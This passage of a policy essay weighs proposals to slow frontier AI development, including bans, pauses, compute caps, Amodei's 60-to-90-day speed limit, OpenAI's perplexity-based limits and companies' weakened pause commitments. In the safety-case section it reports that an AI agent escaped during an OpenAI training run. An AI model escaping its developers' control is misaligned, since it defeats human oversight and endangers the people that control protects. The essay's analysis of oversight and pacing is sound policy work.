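| Ban | Building superintelligence, until certain conditions hold | Governments, probably under a treaty | A major country stays out, or nobody can say where superintelligence begins |
| Pause | All training of more capable models, for a period | Governments, or companies that agree to stop | Chips and ideas accumulate, and developers rush when it ends |
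| Pacing | How soon developers reach a given capability | A regulator, or evaluators inside the companies | Capability slows but still outruns safeguards |
| Cap on research computing | The chips a company may use for AI research | Inspectors who track chips and their use | Better methods get more out of the same chips |
| Waiting period | The use of a new model to help build the next | Evaluators with access to internal records | Capability research passes as safety research |
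| Safety-case thresholds | Training or release beyond set levels of capability | A regulator or outside reviewers | Reviewers accept a case that rests on a false assumption |

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. By this definition, the last three policies in the table all count as pacing, and a government could combine them.

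A cap on research computing is the easiest of these to quantify. In one of the growth models above, research output varies with the square root of labour and the square root of computing power for experiments. Under that model, halving the chips for experiments would slow research by only about 29%. If the cap also halved the AI labour that runs on those chips, output would fall by half.

Safety-case thresholds come closer to the main concern, whether a system is safe. But somebody has to judge the safety case, and Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. OpenAI had a safety case for the training run from which an agent escaped in September, but one of the safety case's main assumptions was false. Lifland therefore sees more promise in capping research computing for now. Counting chips takes less judgement than assessing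 a safety case, though inspectors would still have to decide which uses count as research.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had begun work.

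According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, he would use the extra time to work on alignment and interpretability, develop better tests, and fix operational weaknesses such as poor monitoring and leaky test environments. He also suggested checkpoints, where a model that reached a given capability could advance only if there was evidence that it had specific safety properties.

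In November he turned these ideas into five principles for an American law:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit the models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The pace of frontier development depends on progress in safety.

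The government could block a release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk. States could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Amodei on state laws and liability.

The speed limit, the most original part of the proposal, would bar a company for 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

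Making a company wait before it uses a new model in its own research slows that research most when AI is improving itself fastest. Suppose the wait is 90 days and the company's current model makes its researchers twice as productive. If the new model would make them 2.2 times as productive, they could have done the same 90 days of work in about 82 days, so the wait sets them back about eight days. If the new model would make them four times as productive, the wait sets them back 45 days.

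Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself that exempts safety research. It also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

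Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because only the company knew the original date and it will decide when it is ready. The blogger does believe that something was delayed, because in its October share prospectus Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. He also points out that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. Embedded evaluators could check both the delay and how Anthropic classifies its research, so the objection is a good argument for Amodei's third principle.

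### OpenAI's limits relative to people

In their 30 November statement for OpenAI, Altman and Brockman gave human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control. In its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI had said that stopping development forever was neither possible nor desirable.

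The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still oversee what the models do.

OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity. If the log-perplexities it has published use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and GPT-4's to choosing among 2.5. For a model with a log-perplexity of 0.68, the lower end of the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities, the figure would be just under two. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) says this range is an extrapolation, not his proposed limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*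 reports that he has named neither a first limit nor a date for it.

OpenAI's own graph shows a serious weakness in limiting perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although they came almost three years apart. A limit that allowed GPT-4 and nothing much better would also have allowed GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss, the logarithm of perplexity, does not depend on reinforcement learning.

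Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, and he published Anthropic's own curve in response to Pachocki's. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. Pacing would have to rely mostly on those other measurements whenever progress came from reinforcement learning.

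It is also unclear who would enforce the limits. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figures come from tests on its internal code. Outsiders therefore cannot reproduce them. Altman and Brockman did not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. According to Diario TI, the main difference between the two plans is that OpenAI relies on agreement among companies, whereas Amodei wants the law to decide.

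### Whether companies would keep to an agreement

Altman and Brockman argue that a company that slows down unilaterally cannot know whether its rivals are doing the same. How much verification would help depends on what each company wants. In an invented example, two companies each get a payoff of 8 if both slow down and 3 if both race, and a company that slows down while its rival races gets 0. The outcome then depends on the payoff a company gets by racing while its rival slows down.

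If a company gets 6 from winning alone, it prefers a joint slowdown. It will slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same, and evaluators inside both companies could provide that confidence. If it gets 10 from winning alone, it will race whatever its rival does, and inspections will only reveal that it is racing. An agreement would then need a penalty worth more than 3 to make slowing down the better choice in every case.

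The companies talk as if they were in the first situation, but their conduct fits either one. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after their leaders called for a slowdown. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A company that wanted a joint slowdown but distrusted its rivals might also keep releasing models.

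Amodei also hopes that companies will compete on safety. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to use it, and that staying there also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Companies can copy a practice that takes little effort without falling behind, but a company that copies a slower pace loses some ground.

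### Agreements to halt

The 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence includes conditions for lifting the ban but no way to enforce it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed one in a November 2025 paper, which describes an international agreement led by the United States and China. Governments would limit the computation used in any training run, track AI chips, and check how their owners used them. People could keep using current AI applications.

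The agreement would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect. This ban is the most intrusive part of the agreement, but without it the limit on computation would soon become ineffective. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after five years a training run of the permitted size could achieve what would take 243 times as much computation today. The researchers think their plan would be technically sound if governments adopted it immediately. They concede that the political will does not exist and that new ways of building AI could undermine the plan.

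Lifland would start by pausing American AI research, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race, while looking for ways to slow China down.

### What the delays would gain

The AI Futures Project has used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of Amodei's measures. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

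These figures are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland describes both estimates for the longer wait as highly uncertain. The figures assume that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small upgrades.

In the model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, so a run that starts in January should be better than one that started in November.

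Amodei calls the delay "very substantial". He is thinking of a race in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Both assessments can be right, because a delay can badly hurt a company's business while barely changing when the world gets dangerous AI. If a rival takes the lead in the meantime, the world may gain no time. The security fixes still have some value, since a stolen model could end up with someone who has no safeguards.

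The modelled delays are only as reliable as the forecast behind them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much this would speed up progress in capability. If the effect were small, a waiting period would gain less time, but there would also be less need for one.

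### A year or two, or many years

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the AI Futures Project expects his waiting period to add only two months before AI research is fully automated. To gain a year or more, he would need a much longer wait, or strict limits under his fifth principle.

Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Part of his disagreement with Amodei may be about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the risk is 20% and research halves it every two years. Two years would bring it down to 10%, but getting it to 1% would take almost nine years. The rest is about how quickly research would reduce the risk, including how much AI could help. According to The Free Press Journal, Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining.

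China makes either target harder to reach. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies slowed down alone for two years and Chinese companies kept their pace, the American companies would lose their lead well before the two years were over. Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China, and he supports three bills, including one on chip security. Tighter controls might lengthen the lead, and Chinese developers might slow down if they had fewer American advances to learn from. But these effects would have to add at least another year to make a two-year slowdown possible without China's agreement. Lifland concludes that a slowdown of many years would probably require international coordination, which seems right.

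China might agree to limits and then secretly break them, a risk Amodei raises. This is a reason to design limits that inspectors can check from outside, such as limits on large clusters of chips. It is a weaker reason to refuse negotiations, because Rendall and colleagues do not think China yet appears determined to race to superintelligence.

### The price of waiting

Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. This is one of his reasons for rejecting a complete pause.

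Delaying superintelligence could allow many deaths that it would have prevented, but their number has an upper bound. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points would save more of the people now alive than it would let die. A ten-year delay would have to lower that chance by about 7.5 points, which is more than Carlsmith's original estimate of the entire risk, about 5%.

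Someone who accepted that estimate and cared only about people now alive could therefore support a short delay and reject a long one. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, since extinction would prevent them from existing. People could also keep using today's AI for medicine in the meantime, which strengthens the case further.

A pause could also lead to a rush when it ended. If the supply of chips tripled each year, the first training run after a two-year pause could be nine times as large as the last one before it. Developers would take one big step instead of several small ones, which would make safeguards more likely to fail. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2023 for preferring a gradual transition to a sudden one. This is a strong objection to a pause that has a fixed end date and restricts only training, but a much weaker one to limits that rise in stages or a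 cap that also covers chips.

Another critic of the plan, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that rules only the richest companies can afford to follow would let those companies write the rules and shut out competitors. He also complained that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it.

Companies have a motive to write rules that suit them, so legislators should not leave the drafting to Anthropic. But a speed limit on frontier models would restrict the largest developers first, and a start-up that builds products on other companies' models would not need to follow it. Amodei partly answers the worry about officials by asking for a well-defined administrative process instead of secret, arbitrary decisions. Cooperation between companies raises a similar problem, because antitrust law normally forbids competitors from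 agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions for safety, but companies could abuse them without outside scrutiny.

### Promises under pressure

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capability. In February 2026 it dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Pressure to cut corners is greatest in a close race, so the new policy removed the promise when it was most needed.

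Before this happened, Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had defended revisable commitments in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He compares early safety commitments to the first version of a product and argues that companies should adopt them before the science is mature, notice what goes wrong, and improve them. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions.

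That is a sensible way to develop a testing procedure, which revision can improve. But a promise to pause is meant to bind the company even when pausing would hurt its business. Anthropic can reply that pausing alone would achieve little if less careful rivals continued. That may be true, but if so it was also true in 2023, and it suggests that nobody should rely on one company's promise to pause.

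Anthropic's conduct has been better than the change in policy might suggest. Nine months after dropping the promise, it delayed a training run while its rivals were close behind. But Anthropic alone decides how long the delay lasts. OpenAI has committed to even less. In *our principles*, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and rival developers to solve serious problems before going further. It doesn't say what would start such a period, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken its word.

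### The position of the US government

A law could bind every American company at once, but the US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Good auditors might make a dangerous project less likely to go ahead, but these measures do not limit how quickly a company may make its AI more capable.

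The government has also set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel, which could give the two countries some practice cooperating. But neither country has agreed to slow down, and Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development.

Voters may be more willing to slow AI development. Common Dreams has reported that 68% back a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar for a pause. The Democrats won sweeping victories in November's midterm elections, and some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. But Trump could veto a bill to slow development, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

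The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that the waiting period is already in force in January 2027, when the new Congress first meets. A law that took another year to pass would gain less time than the model predicts. By then, if the shortest forecasts are right, AI might be doing nearly all the research that the law was supposed to slow.
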